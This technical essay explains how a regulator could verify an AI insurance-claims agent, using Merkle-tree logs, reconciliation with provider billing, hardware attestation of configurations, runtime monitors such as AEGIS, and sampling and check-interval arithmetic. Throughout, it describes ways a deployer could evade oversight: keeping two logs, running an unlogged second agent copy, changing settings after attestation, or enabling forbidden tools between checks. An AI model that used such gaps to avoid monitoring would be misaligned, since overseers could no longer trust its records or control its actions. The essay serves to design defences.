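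Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that, in June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. Smith explains that following the European standards gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law presumes it complies with the Act. The catalogue entry for the European version of the international standard lists a publication date of 14 June 2027, which would leave companies less than six months before the first deadline, in December 2027.

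### From a hash to a Merkle tree

A log is tamper-evident if anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of it can detect later changes. The fingerprint is a hash, a fixed-length code that a hash function calculates from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing €400 to €40 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash.

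Storing a hash beside each entry would achieve little. An engineer who edited entry 5 could calculate its new hash and replace the old one. A hash chain ties the entries together by including the previous hash in each calculation:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. An edit to entry 5 now changes hashes 5, 6, 7 and 8. The engineer could still recalculate all four in a fraction of a second. But if the regulator already holds the original hash 8, the new chain will not match it.

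Checking an entry in a long chain is slow because the inspector has to follow every link between the entry and the fingerprint. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that with a hash chain, proving that a random event belongs to a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data. The paper's tree-based design needed 3 kilobytes.

In a Merkle tree, the computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This last hash, the root, is the fingerprint of the whole log. The eight entries for the burst pipe form this tree:

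```
                     root
                /            \
           h1-4                h5-8
          /    \              /    \
      h1-2      h3-4      h5-6      h7-8
      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
     h1  h2    h3  h4    h5  h6    h7  h8
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to a log with a particular root. Suppose the inspector holds the root and wants to check entry 5, the refused payment. The insurer supplies the entry and three hashes: h6, h7-8 and h1-4. The inspector then does the following:

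1. Hash entry 5 to get h5.
2. Combine h5 with h6 to get h5-6.
3. Combine h5-6 with h7-8 to get h5-8.
4. Combine h1-4 with h5-8 to get the root, and compare it with the one on file.

If the insurer had changed the entry, the final hash would not match. The proof does not show the inspector the contents of the other seven entries.

An inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the log adds only one hash. For a million entries, log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9, so the proof needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A list of all million hashes would take up 32 megabytes.

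A log keeps growing, so the regulator also needs to know that no old entry has changed or disappeared. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log begins with the same entries as an earlier version. Suppose the regulator received one root when the claim had six entries and another when it had eight. The insurer supplies h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The regulator combines the first two hashes, which must give the old root. It then combines h5-6 with h7-8, and h1-4 with the result, which must give the new root. If the insurer had deleted entry 5 after sending the first root, it could not produce hashes that satisfied both calculations.

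*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives exact rules for inclusion and consistency proofs. For a log of n entries, a consistency proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, so a million entries require no more than 21. The rules also put one marker in front of each entry and another in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

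The document is an experimental internet specification for logging certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. Website owners can search such logs for certificates they never requested. According to the specification, the same mechanism could log any kind of data. A regulator would therefore not need to invent a new one for AI.

### Depositing the fingerprint

None of this helps if the insurer holds the only copy of the root, because the insurer could rewrite the log and calculate a new root. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that someone with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history in their own signed log and sign it again, and only a person with an earlier export could detect the change. The insurer should therefore send each new root, with the number of entries, to someone it does not control, such as the regulator or an auditor.

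The insurer could still change any entry written after the latest deposit. An engineer would have up to a day to edit the log with daily deposits, or up to an hour with hourly ones. Hourly deposits would take up only about 280 kilobytes a year, so there is little reason to deposit less often.

Crosby and Wallach go further by having the log produce a new signed fingerprint for every event. The machine that reported the event immediately passes the fingerprint to auditors. They warn that a log keeper who knows nobody will check a particular fingerprint can tamper with the events it covers. The regulator should therefore request consistency proofs often enough that every deposited root is eventually included in one.

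An evasive insurer might also keep two logs, showing one to the regulator and the other to its auditor. Each log would be consistent by itself. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem outside their specification and say that users must therefore treat a log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the fingerprints they receive, or that the keeper of the log publish them. If the regulator and the auditor found different roots for the same number of entries, they would know that the insurer had kept two logs.

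Shiina and colleagues found a related gap in systems that run on protected hardware. The hardware can provide evidence of which logging software was running, but not of which log the agent used. Two logging services can therefore both run the expected software and pass every check while the agent writes to one and the user reads the other. CORDE ties each agent to a single log, identified by a cryptographic key. The insurer's regulator would similarly need to know that the gateway writes to the log whose roots the regulator receives.

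Tamper evidence does not stop the insurer from destroying the log. The regulator would still have the roots, but nobody can reconstruct entries from them. A failed proof also may not show whether a deletion was deliberate or caused by a broken disk. The insurer should keep copies in at least two places. The regulator should make an unexplained loss a breach in its own right, because otherwise an insurer with something to hide might prefer to lose the whole log.

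### False and missing entries

A Merkle tree can reveal changes to a log entry, but not whether the entry was true when it was written. If the auxiliary operator at Seabrook had entered his false "SAT" marks in a tamper-evident log, every proof would have succeeded. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious source can insert garbage, and their guarantee covers only what happens to an entry after it correctly enters the log. Shiina and colleagues mention a subtler possibility, in which an operator records information in encrypted or disguised form, so that the entry is unaltered but the reader can't understand it.

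The proofs also cannot detect events that were never logged. If a second copy of the agent bypassed the gateway, the log would still be consistent. Numbering the entries would not help, because the missing events would never have been numbered.

An export can mislead even when no one intends to deceive. Oswal and Cadeddu note that every record in an export can pass verification while other records are missing. An export should state the period it covers and whether it is complete, and software that cannot determine whether it is complete should mark it as not complete. They say their own system once got this wrong and that they have since fixed it.

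The rules for certificates suggest a way to make omissions harder. A log returns a signed receipt for each certificate it accepts, and browsers are eventually meant to refuse certificates that are not in a log, which would force the companies that issue certificates to log them. A bank could likewise refuse any transfer from the agent's account without a receipt from the log, so the insurer could no longer make unlogged payments from that account. However, the bank would need new software, and someone would still have to check that the amounts matched, because the receipt would show only that an entry existed.

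### Comparing the log with an independent record

The more general remedy is to compare the log with someone else's record of the same activity. Suppose the provider bills the insurer for 1,240,000 calls that its agent made to the model in a quarter, but the gateway logged only 1,198,000.

(1,240,000 − 1,198,000) ÷ 1,240,000 = 42,000 ÷ 1,240,000 ≈ 3.4%

So 3.4% of the calls are missing from the log. At 21 calls per claim, they would be enough to handle about 2,000 claims.

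There may be an innocent explanation. The insurer's software might repeat a call after a timeout, so that the provider bills for two and the gateway logs one. The companies might also end the quarter at different hours, or the insurer's engineers might have used the same account for tests. To find out, the insurer needs to match individual calls in the provider's records to the gateway's log. If the gateway stores the identifier that the provider assigns to each call, software can list the 42,000 calls missing from the log.

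The pattern of the missing calls often indicates the cause. Isolated missing calls, each a few seconds before a logged call with the same contents, suggest timeouts. A gap of six hours on one night suggests that the log failed while the agent kept running, which would be a fault in the gateway. Complete missing sequences, from opening a claim to paying it, suggest a second copy of the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu use similar reasoning to find agents that a company doesn't know it has. They look for disagreements between sources, such as a running program with a credential that appears nowhere in the company's code.

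Equal totals would not prove that the log was complete, because the insurer could add 42,000 invented entries. This is another reason to match calls by identifier.

If the provider will release only a sample of its records, the regulator can choose 100 calls at random from the provider's list and ask the insurer for an inclusion proof for each. With 3.4% of calls missing from the insurer's log, the chance that all 100 are in it is 0.966¹⁰⁰, or about 3%. The regulator must draw the sample from the provider's list, because a sample drawn from the insurer's log could not include any missing calls. Sampling is much less likely to detect small omissions. If only 0.1% of calls were missing, a sample of 100 would reveal the problem about one time in ten.

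Each independent record covers only some of the agent's activity. The provider can count calls to its model, but it would not know about a second copy of the agent that used another provider or an open-weight model on the insurer's own machines. The bank's list of transfers would include that copy's payments. An outside e-mail service could supply a list of messages. But if the agent only read a customer's file in the insurer's own database, probably nobody outside the insurer would have a record of it. The comparison is also much less useful if the deployer and the provider are the same company.

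Comparisons also need a pass criterion. The regulator might require an explanation for every unmatched payment, because there are relatively few and each one moves money. For calls to the model, it could let the insurer leave perhaps 0.1% unexplained, as long as the unmatched calls do not form complete claims. These thresholds are illustrative, and a regulator should set them after seeing how large the discrepancies are at deployers it has reason to trust.

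### Privacy and storage

A complete log of household claims would contain names, addresses, bank details and descriptions of burglaries. It would be a second store of personal data, and inspectors and engineers who never needed the claim files might gain access to it.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. At 2 kilobytes per entry, 1,240,000 entries would take up about 2.5 gigabytes a quarter. Saving 40 kilobytes of text for each call would raise this to about 50 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive memory card. Photographs need more space, but the claims database already holds them, so the log can store a hash of each one. The calculations also need little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009. At that rate, it could have logged all the insurer's entries for the quarter in about 12 minutes.

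The insurer should therefore choose what to record mainly according to what the tests need. When an agent attempts an action that no rule covers, Oswal and Cadeddu's system stores the names of the parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive. The table has no column for values, so an engineer cannot save them there by mistake. The insurer must log payment amounts, however, because an inspector needs them to test the threshold. For an e-mail, it could log whether the address matched the claim file and store only a hash of the message.

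A plain hash does little to protect short pieces of data. There are only a billion nine-digit telephone numbers, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. The insurer should add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and store that number with the original. If the insurer later deletes both, nobody can recover the data from the hash by guessing.

If the insurer erases an entry but keeps its hash, the proofs for all other entries will still work. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to attach attributes to events so that the keeper of a log can delete old events under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else. For example, the insurer could mark each entry with the date on which it may be deleted.

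A log can store more than each party is allowed to read. In CORDE, users can read every record about their own data, while the provider can read only the records of data sent to it. The insurer's regulator could likewise receive the hourly roots, which contain no readable customer data, and request full entries only for the claims in its sample.

The hardest choice is how long to keep the details. If inspectors came once a year and the insurer kept its log for six months, half the evidence would be gone before they arrived. The insurer should keep amounts, approvals and configuration changes until the next inspection is over. It could delete the text of customers' messages much sooner, but an inspector could not then find out whether a fraudster's e-mail had caused an odd payment. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the messages longer for claims with a refusal, a complaint or an unmatched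 call, and for a random sample of other claims.

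## Proving which configuration is running

The insurer's log of the burst-pipe claim begins with a fingerprint of the configuration in force. The insurer's own software writes that entry, so an evasive insurer could enter the approved fingerprint while running a different configuration.

Remote attestation is much harder to fake. A distant machine's hardware produces a cryptographically signed statement of which software the machine loaded. The signing key sits inside the processor, and the insurer cannot extract it. To prevent an administrator from rewriting the software after it loads, the software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. An administrator can still switch the machine off, but cannot read the program's memory or edit the program from outside.

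*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) explains that the first of these environments protected single programs and had too little memory for most AI work. Newer ones from AMD, Intel and Amazon hold a whole virtual machine, which has room for all the insurer's agent software.

### From start-up to a signed report

RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, names the parties to an attestation. The attester is the machine under examination, the verifier checks its evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. In the insurer's case, the attester is the machine that runs the agent's software and the gateway. The regulator could take both of the other roles, or hire a specialist firm as verifier. A check would go as follows:

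1. The insurer packs the operating system, the agent's software and its settings into one machine image. The regulator approves the image and keeps the expected measurement on file.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each component and combines the hashes into a measurement.
3. The regulator sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the challenge together and returns them as a report.
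5. The regulator checks the report.

Manufacturers differ in how they calculate the measurement, but a common method resembles the hash chain in a log:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

Here cᵢ is the i-th component to load. If an engineer adds a web-search tool to the file of tool definitions, the final measurement no longer matches the recorded one.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) divides the last step into three checks. The signature must trace back to a certificate from the processor's manufacturer, the measurement must match the approved value, and the challenge must be fresh. Without the challenge, the insurer could save Monday's report and resend it on Tuesday after changing the software.

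An evasive insurer could still use one compliant machine to answer challenges and another to process claims. To prevent this, the protected machine can create its own encryption key and include the public half in the signed report. Anyone who opens a connection with that key then knows that the measured machine is at the other end. The payment service could refuse requests sent outside such a connection, or the bank could do so if the regulator does not trust the insurer. A copy of the agent with different settings could then not pay anyone.

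This would also help limit how many copies of a model run at once. Anyone who has the weights can run many copies, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that only tying the model to particular hardware can enforce a limit.

The checks are simple enough to run on an ordinary computer. In *confidential processing* (2026), jer and extro describe a journal app that can send text to a model on a rented machine in Microsoft's cloud. The app first verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, then checks a fresh signed statement of what the machine started and separate evidence from the graphics processor (GPU). It also refuses processors whose firmware is older than a set minimum. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The approved values are built into the app's open-source code, so the company cannot change them without visibly releasing a new version.

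### Which of the insurer's limits fit into the image

The insurer buys access to its model, so the model runs on the provider's machines and the rest of the agent runs on the insurer's. An attestation of the insurer's machine would cover the limits only in part:

| Limit | What the measured image can contain | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version name that the gateway puts in each request | The model that the provider actually runs |
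| Tools | The five definitions, and a rule that removes any others | The software behind each tool |
| Code execution | A read-only system with no programs for running scripts | Programs on the tools' own servers |
| Network access | A rule that allows three hosts and the provider | What those hosts do with the data |
| Human approval | A rule that holds requests above €2,000 until a handler approves | The payment service's records and settings |
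| Tool calls | The counter and its limit of 40 | Calls by another copy of the agent |
| Quality of review | Nothing | The handlers |

The measured image has to contain the network access rule because a trusted execution environment does not supply one. Shiina and colleagues point out that running software in a protected virtual machine does not restrict where the software sends data. An agent with open internet access could pass attestation as easily as one without it, so the regulator has to know what the approved image permits.

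Suppose a software company runs the insurer's policy look-up on its own server. The image can fix the server's address and the tool's description, but the company could change what the server does without affecting the hash. CORDE, the logging system that Shiina and colleagues built, had the same limit. In their main experiment, the tools ran on an ordinary machine outside the protected environment. The researchers found a matching log entry for each of the 13,402 requests that reached the tools. This showed that the agent's side had logged its calls correctly, but it gave no evidence about the tools' own software.

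The software company could have its server attested too. CORDE already does this with its two main parts, the service that runs the agent and the service that keeps the log, which verify each other before they exchange data. If the insurer extended this to all its tools, the regulator would have to approve several images instead of one and review each supplier's updates. It would make sense to start with the payment service, where a hidden change could do the most damage.

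A deployer that runs an open-weight model itself can bring the model inside the boundary. CORDE used Qwen3-32B, whose weights take up about 64 gigabytes, too much to pack conveniently into an image. The image instead contains hashes of the weight files and a small program that checks the downloaded files against them before the model loads. The attestation also covers the commands that start each program and the outside folders each program can open, because otherwise an operator could start approved software with an unapproved option.

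The GPU also needs an attestation because it does most of the model's computing. In CORDE, a program in the measured image checks the GPU, and the model starts only if the check succeeds. The verifier then has to examine only the processor's report, but this relies on the program being correct. The journal app checks the GPU's evidence directly. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype for Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 GPU, also combines the processor and GPU attestations, while letting verifiers check the basis for trusting each one separately.

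### Changes after start-up

A measurement describes the software as it was when it loaded. If the insurer's software reads the approval threshold from a database every hour, an engineer can raise the threshold at noon and the machine's report at one o'clock will not show the change. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about the credentials that companies issue to running programs, which show that a trusted container is connected but not what the program inside it will do next.

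The simplest remedy is to fix every important setting in the image and make the files read-only, but then even a harmless change produces a new hash. For example, the regulator has already approved any call budget from 30 to 40, but the insurer would need eleven approved images to use the whole range. The image could instead contain code that accepts only values in the approved range and adds the current value to each signed attestation report, which has room for extra data. The regulator can trust the value because it knows which program supplied it.

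Another approach is to keep checking the agent as it works. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that does this for AI agents on supercomputers. On each machine, a monitor in the operating system intercepts the agent's attempts to open files, connect to addresses or start tools. Once a second it sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which compares the actions with a list of what the agent's task allows. The verifier also issues random challenges so the monitor cannot hold back evidence. Depending on how serious a breach is, the system slows the agent's job, withdraws its file access, suspends it or ends it.

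AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that the researchers implemented, with a median delay under a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate work they tested. In a separate comparison, the list of permitted actions caught 75% of attacks by itself. Reaching 100% required adding patterns of known attacks, so an unfamiliar attack that stays within the permitted actions might get through.

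A monitor like this would detect within seconds that the insurer's agent had started using a web-search tool on Monday morning, whereas a report from the last start-up would not show it. AEGIS assumes that the attacker has no administrator access and the people running the computers are honest, but an evasive insurer would control the monitor and its signing keys. The monitor could produce evidence against the insurer only if it were part of the approved image and ran in the protected environment with the agent. The start-up report would then show that the right monitor was in place, and the monitor would detect changes made after start-up.

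### Linking a running model to its safety test

The regulator also wants to know that the running model is the one that passed the safety assessment. Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol to check this even if the model's developer and the auditor distrust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train on them.

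The model's supplier and the test's supplier first verify an attestation from a protected environment, then encrypt their files so that only this environment can open them. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. When the model later goes into service in another protected environment, the software there compares the model's hash with the one in the statement and stops if they differ. The software can also sign each answer, so a user can later show which tested model produced it.

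The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on three benchmarks of 500 prompts each, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protected environments that had no GPU, so they compressed the model to fit and used CPU cores.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
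| Protected, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Unprotected, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Unprotected, 8 cores, same hourly price as the first | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Unprotected GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the paper's prices show that this ratio is for the unprotected four-core machine ($2.61 ÷ $0.12 ≈ 21.8, with rounding). The protected machine cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU, since protection made the same four cores only 2.2 times as expensive. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 300-token reply would take nearly three minutes, which is tolerable for a safety test run once per model version but hardly practical for an insurer settling claims.

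GPUs with their own protected mode should add much less overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to perhaps five times, but they did not build that version. CORDE ran on such a GPU, an Nvidia H100, and took an average of 154 seconds per task, with about 19 tool calls in each. Both versions the researchers timed ran in protected mode, so the comparison measured the overhead of logging, not of protection. The insurer would need a comparison of the same GPU with protection on and off, which neither experiment made. The insurer could do this itself by running a few hundred past claims both ways.

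Qwen3-32B completed only 13% of the tasks in that experiment, with or without the logging. The researchers attribute the low rate to the choice of model and agent set-up. An insurer that needs a stronger model will probably have to buy access from a provider, in which case only the provider can attest the machines that run it.

Bicakci applies attestation to single decisions. The proposed system would help a public agency score grant applications and would produce a signed bundle for each. The bundle links a hash of the original application, a hash of the cleaned-up text the model received, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time and the result. An applicant who suspected the agency had left out part of the application could have an auditor check the hashes.

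The insurer could produce a similar bundle for every claim. A customer whose claim it refused could then show an ombudsman that the agent never received one of the photographs. The customer can hash their own copy of the photograph, so this check doesn't depend on the insurer's honesty about what arrived. Ansari is less optimistic about certificates for single outputs than about attestation in general, and estimates that they need perhaps five to ten years of research and development.

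### What the model providers offer

In May 2026, none of the four large providers that Ansari compared supplied this kind of proof through its model API. Google and Amazon already rented out machines with trusted execution environments, and Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs had a protected mode. Ansari therefore attributes the lack of proof to product decisions rather than missing technology, and thinks providers could meet a legal requirement within two to three years.

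This may slightly understate the technical difficulty. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected GPUs could not yet work together on one model, and the largest models need several. A provider that offers attestation also has to publish a new approved value whenever it updates the software that serves its models, which is a burden if updates are weekly.

The nearest equivalent in May was a signature that Anthropic and Google attached to a model's reasoning. The signature lets the provider confirm that text sent back to it came from its own model and is unaltered. An outsider can't use the signature to tell which model produced the text.

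Since then, some providers have begun to offer protected services. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere moved Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation, onto protected hardware. Cohere also plans to publish the software that serves the models, so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't keep or leak data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). On 25 November OpenAI announced that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. The feature was at the alpha stage and had no published price, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI describes the machines that run it as "attested confidential environments", Faisal reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*.

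Anthropic announced a different arrangement in September, in which customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. This gives customers control over the stored data but doesn't prove which software processes it.

These services are designed to protect customers' secrets, but a regulator needs to know which model version is running. A report may prove that the provider's staff cannot read the insurer's claims, yet not identify the model version. The insurer should therefore ask its provider to include the hash of the model's weights in the attestation, as CORDE does, and to publish which hash belongs to which version name.

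Privacy can also remove a source of outside evidence. If the provider cannot read the insurer's requests, it can no longer check whether the tool definitions in them match the approved ones, although it can presumably still count calls for billing. The attested software would have to make the comparison and release only the result. OpenAI is developing similar automated safety reviews for misuse, whose findings its staff can act on without seeing the conversation.

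A provider that lets customers run its model on their own machines could keep some control through attestation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a format for stating the conditions that serving software must meet to use a model's weights. If those conditions included the regulator's approved measurement, a system with an altered configuration could not run the model. The format is still at an early stage. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

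### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would remove the need to trust a processor. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then supplies a proof with each answer that the committed model produced it from the stated input. Anyone can check the proof, and the model stays secret.

Producing the proofs takes far too much time and computing power for routine use. Ansari puts both at orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable for a leading model, and found no large provider that offered the proofs. Bicakci reaches the same conclusion for models with tens of billions of parameters. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the reply it covers, proving a three-second reply would take 50 minutes, and proving a claim with 21 such calls to the model would take more than 17 hours.

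Researchers have produced proofs for small models, and some reduce the computation needed by proving only selected parts of a model's computation or by combining proofs with protected hardware. A regulator might eventually use such proofs for occasional spot checks. Even if they required no extra computation, they would cover only the model's arithmetic, not the insurer's tools or payment threshold.

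### What a matching hash leaves open

Attestation replaces trust in the insurer with trust in the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's signing keys leaked, or the manufacturer cooperated with the insurer, false reports would pass every check. With Nitro Enclaves, the verifier depends on Amazon for both the protected hardware and the rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the model or the test questions. Physical attacks are also a risk, especially if the machine is in the insurer's own building.

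A matching hash shows a regulator that the approved software started, but that software may still be unsafe. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes security incidents at two small providers whose main selling point was attested hardware. At one, the affected server was running in a developers' mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the protection worked, but the attested software contained flaws that let an attacker in. Outside reviewers had noted one weakness in that software about three months earlier but missed the two others that the attacker needed.

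A strict verifier can catch the kind of failure in the first incident by rejecting any machine in developers' mode, but catching the second kind requires somebody to examine the software before the regulator approves its hash. Miller reports that no professional had audited such software, apart from one audit in 2025 of a component that several of these providers share. The regulator should also be able to rebuild the image from its source code and obtain the same hash, because otherwise its experts might review one program and approve another.

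Flaws will still emerge after approval. The insurer then needs to install a corrected version quickly, but this changes the hash, and the regulator's check will fail until the regulator approves the new one. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties of these systems. The regulator could let the insurer run an urgent correction for a few days while it reviews the changed lines, provided that the tools, hosts and payment rules stay the same. For larger changes, handlers would take over the claims until the new hash is on file.

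## Setting check intervals and reporting results

The insurer still has to decide how often to run each test, and the regulator has to decide which results it wants to see and how soon.

### How long a fault can go unnoticed

Suppose an engineer adds a web-search tool to the agent and forgets to remove it. The insurer compares the agent's tools with the approved list at a fixed interval, T. If the mistake is equally likely to happen at any moment between two checks, it goes unnoticed for T/2 on average and for T at most. With a check every 31 days, the average is 15.5 days. In that time, an insurer that settles 20,000 claims a month would handle about 10,000 with the forbidden tool available. With hourly checks, it would handle about 13.

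A short deviation is much harder to catch. If the engineer switches the tool on for two hours a week, a spot check finds it only by falling within those two hours. A check at a random time catches a deviation of length d with probability d/T, as long as d is no longer than T. For a weekly check:

d/T = 2 ÷ 168 ≈ 1.2%

A year of weekly checks has only a 46% chance of catching the engineer at least once. If the checks always run on Fridays and the engineer uses the tool only on Mondays, the chance is zero.

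An hourly check would always catch the two-hour deviation, but it would catch a ten-minute one only 17% of the time. The agent can settle four or five claims in ten minutes. Any deviation shorter than the check interval can go undetected, so the insurer needs a continuous record wherever somebody could break a limit briefly and do lasting harm. It needs one for the model version, the tools, the permitted hosts, the payment threshold and the call budget.

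A periodic test is enough to detect a fault that normally lasts until someone corrects it. Handlers who start approving every request unread are unlikely to stop after one afternoon, so a monthly test with planted requests has a good chance of revealing the habit. Checking the firewall requires both a record of rule changes and daily connection attempts. The recorder can also fail, so the insurer should regularly make a harmless rule change and confirm that it appears in the record.

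### How many claims to sample

Software can match every payment with its approval, so nobody needs to sample payments. Other faults come to light only when a person reads the claim, such as an e-mail that gave a customer the wrong reason for a refusal. The arithmetic is the same as for the agent's behavioural tests. If a share p of all claims has such a fault, n randomly chosen claims include at least one with probability:

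1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of claims, the insurer needs n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 claims. Rarer faults need far larger samples:

| Share of claims with the fault | Claims to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample size hardly depends on how many claims an insurer settles. Reading 299 claims is enough whether the insurer settles 20,000 or 200,000, although a small firm with 500 claims would need to read 225 of them. At ten minutes each, 299 claims take about 50 hours, and the 2,995 needed to check for a one-in-a-thousand fault take about 500. A regulator worried about a fault that rare should therefore look for a setting that software can check instead.

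These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who misses half of them needs 598 claims instead of 299. The insurer also has to fix the sample size in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding claims until the result looked good. To pass with one faulty claim in the sample and still show a rate below 1%, it must plan to read 473 claims from the start.

### Changing an interval on evidence

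After a year of clean results, the insurer may ask to run a test less often. American nuclear operators can make such changes without applying to the NRC each time. In 2009 the NRC approved a standard amendment that moves test intervals from the licence to a programme the operator controls, according to the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Guidance on Evaluating One-Time Surveillance Frequency Changes* (2020), which reactor owners' groups wrote for their members.

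The operator first checks whether it has committed to keeping the current interval. It then usually proposes the next standard step, such as from monthly to quarterly tests, and phases in anything longer. Its engineers review the equipment's test history, the manufacturer's advice and the industry's codes, and estimate how the change would affect accident risk. For example, quarterly tests would leave the diesel generator that fails once in 1,000 days out of action about 4.6% of the time, up from 1.6% with monthly tests. The plant's risk model converts that difference into a change in the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core.

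According to the NRC, the increase in risk from a single interval change must stay below one in a million per year for core damage, and below one in ten million per year for a large early release of radioactive material. If the risk model does not include the equipment, both thresholds are ten times stricter. The programme also caps the combined increase from all the plant's interval changes at ten times the single-change thresholds. Without this cap, an operator could make dozens of small changes that added up to a serious risk.

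A panel of the plant's maintenance experts, its test coordinator and an equipment specialist decides whether to approve the change. The operator then monitors the equipment and periodically reassesses the interval. The operator can extend the same interval again only after the equipment passes three tests in a row, or two if the interval is longer than six months. NRC inspectors can look into a changed interval, but their procedure doesn't require an in-depth review of the risk calculation.

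Three passes by themselves are weak evidence, because a machine that fails a third of its tests would still pass three in a row about 30% of the time. The programme is credible mainly because operators also have long test histories and a detailed model of how each failure could contribute to an accident.

An AI regulator would need similar evidence before it let deployers set their own intervals, preferably data from many deployers on how often each kind of control fails, how long the faults last and how much damage they do. Suppose that the insurer's handlers lapse into careless approval once every two years, and that each month of careless approval lets through €30,000 of faulty payments. With monthly tests, a lapse lasts half a month on average, so the expected loss is 0.5 lapses a year × 0.5 months × €30,000 a month = €7,500 a year. With quarterly tests, it is 0.5 × 1.5 × €30,000 = €22,500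 a year. The regulator could compare the extra €15,000 with a threshold, but at present it would have to guess the lapse rate and the monthly loss.

An hourly automated test can produce 300 passes in less than two weeks, but if nobody has changed the firewall in that time, the later passes add almost nothing to the first. The regulator should therefore count the number of updates, rather than hours, through which a control has kept passing. When an operator deploys a new model, the behavioural tests should return to their original intervals, because the earlier results came from a different system.

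One-off extensions of a check interval need more caution here than in a power plant. The Technical Specifications Task Force suggests them for cases such as rescheduling tests during the pandemic, and the panel may then waive the minimum number of passes if it has good technical reasons. The insurer would most want to postpone its test of the handlers when claims pile up during a storm, which is also when the handlers are most likely to approve payments without reading them.

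### The insurer's schedule

The schedule below keeps the intervals from the insurer's original limits and adds a weekly test of the recorder and a quarterly review of sampled claims. The last column shows how long the insurer has to carry out a missed test after discovering the lapse. All values are illustrative.

| Limit or control | Continuous record | Scheduled test | Time allowed after a missed test |
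|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version name in every reply | Weekly: request a different model | 1 day |
| Tools | Every change to the definitions | Hourly: compare with the approved list | 1 hour |
| Code execution | Every program that starts | Daily: try to run a script | 4 hours |
| Network access | Every rule change and blocked connection | Daily: try the permitted hosts and one other address | 4 hours |
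| Human approval | Every payment and approval | Weekly: match them; attempt an unapproved €2,001 | 1 day |
| Tool calls | Every call | Daily: count calls per claim | 4 hours |
| Quality of review | Time and outcome of every approval | Monthly: insert 20 faulty requests | 3 days |
| Treatment of customers | Full record of each claim | Quarterly: read 299 random claims | 2 weeks |
| Change recorder | None | Weekly: make a harmless change and look for the entry | 1 day |

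This adds up to 2,500 tests in a 91-day quarter. Software can run almost all of them, at random times within each interval. Most of the human work is reading the sampled claims and preparing the planted requests.

Each test must be an as-found check, so engineers must run it before installing any update due the same day. If they miss a test, they must still run it before installing an update. Otherwise, they learn nothing about the state the agent was in when the test was due.

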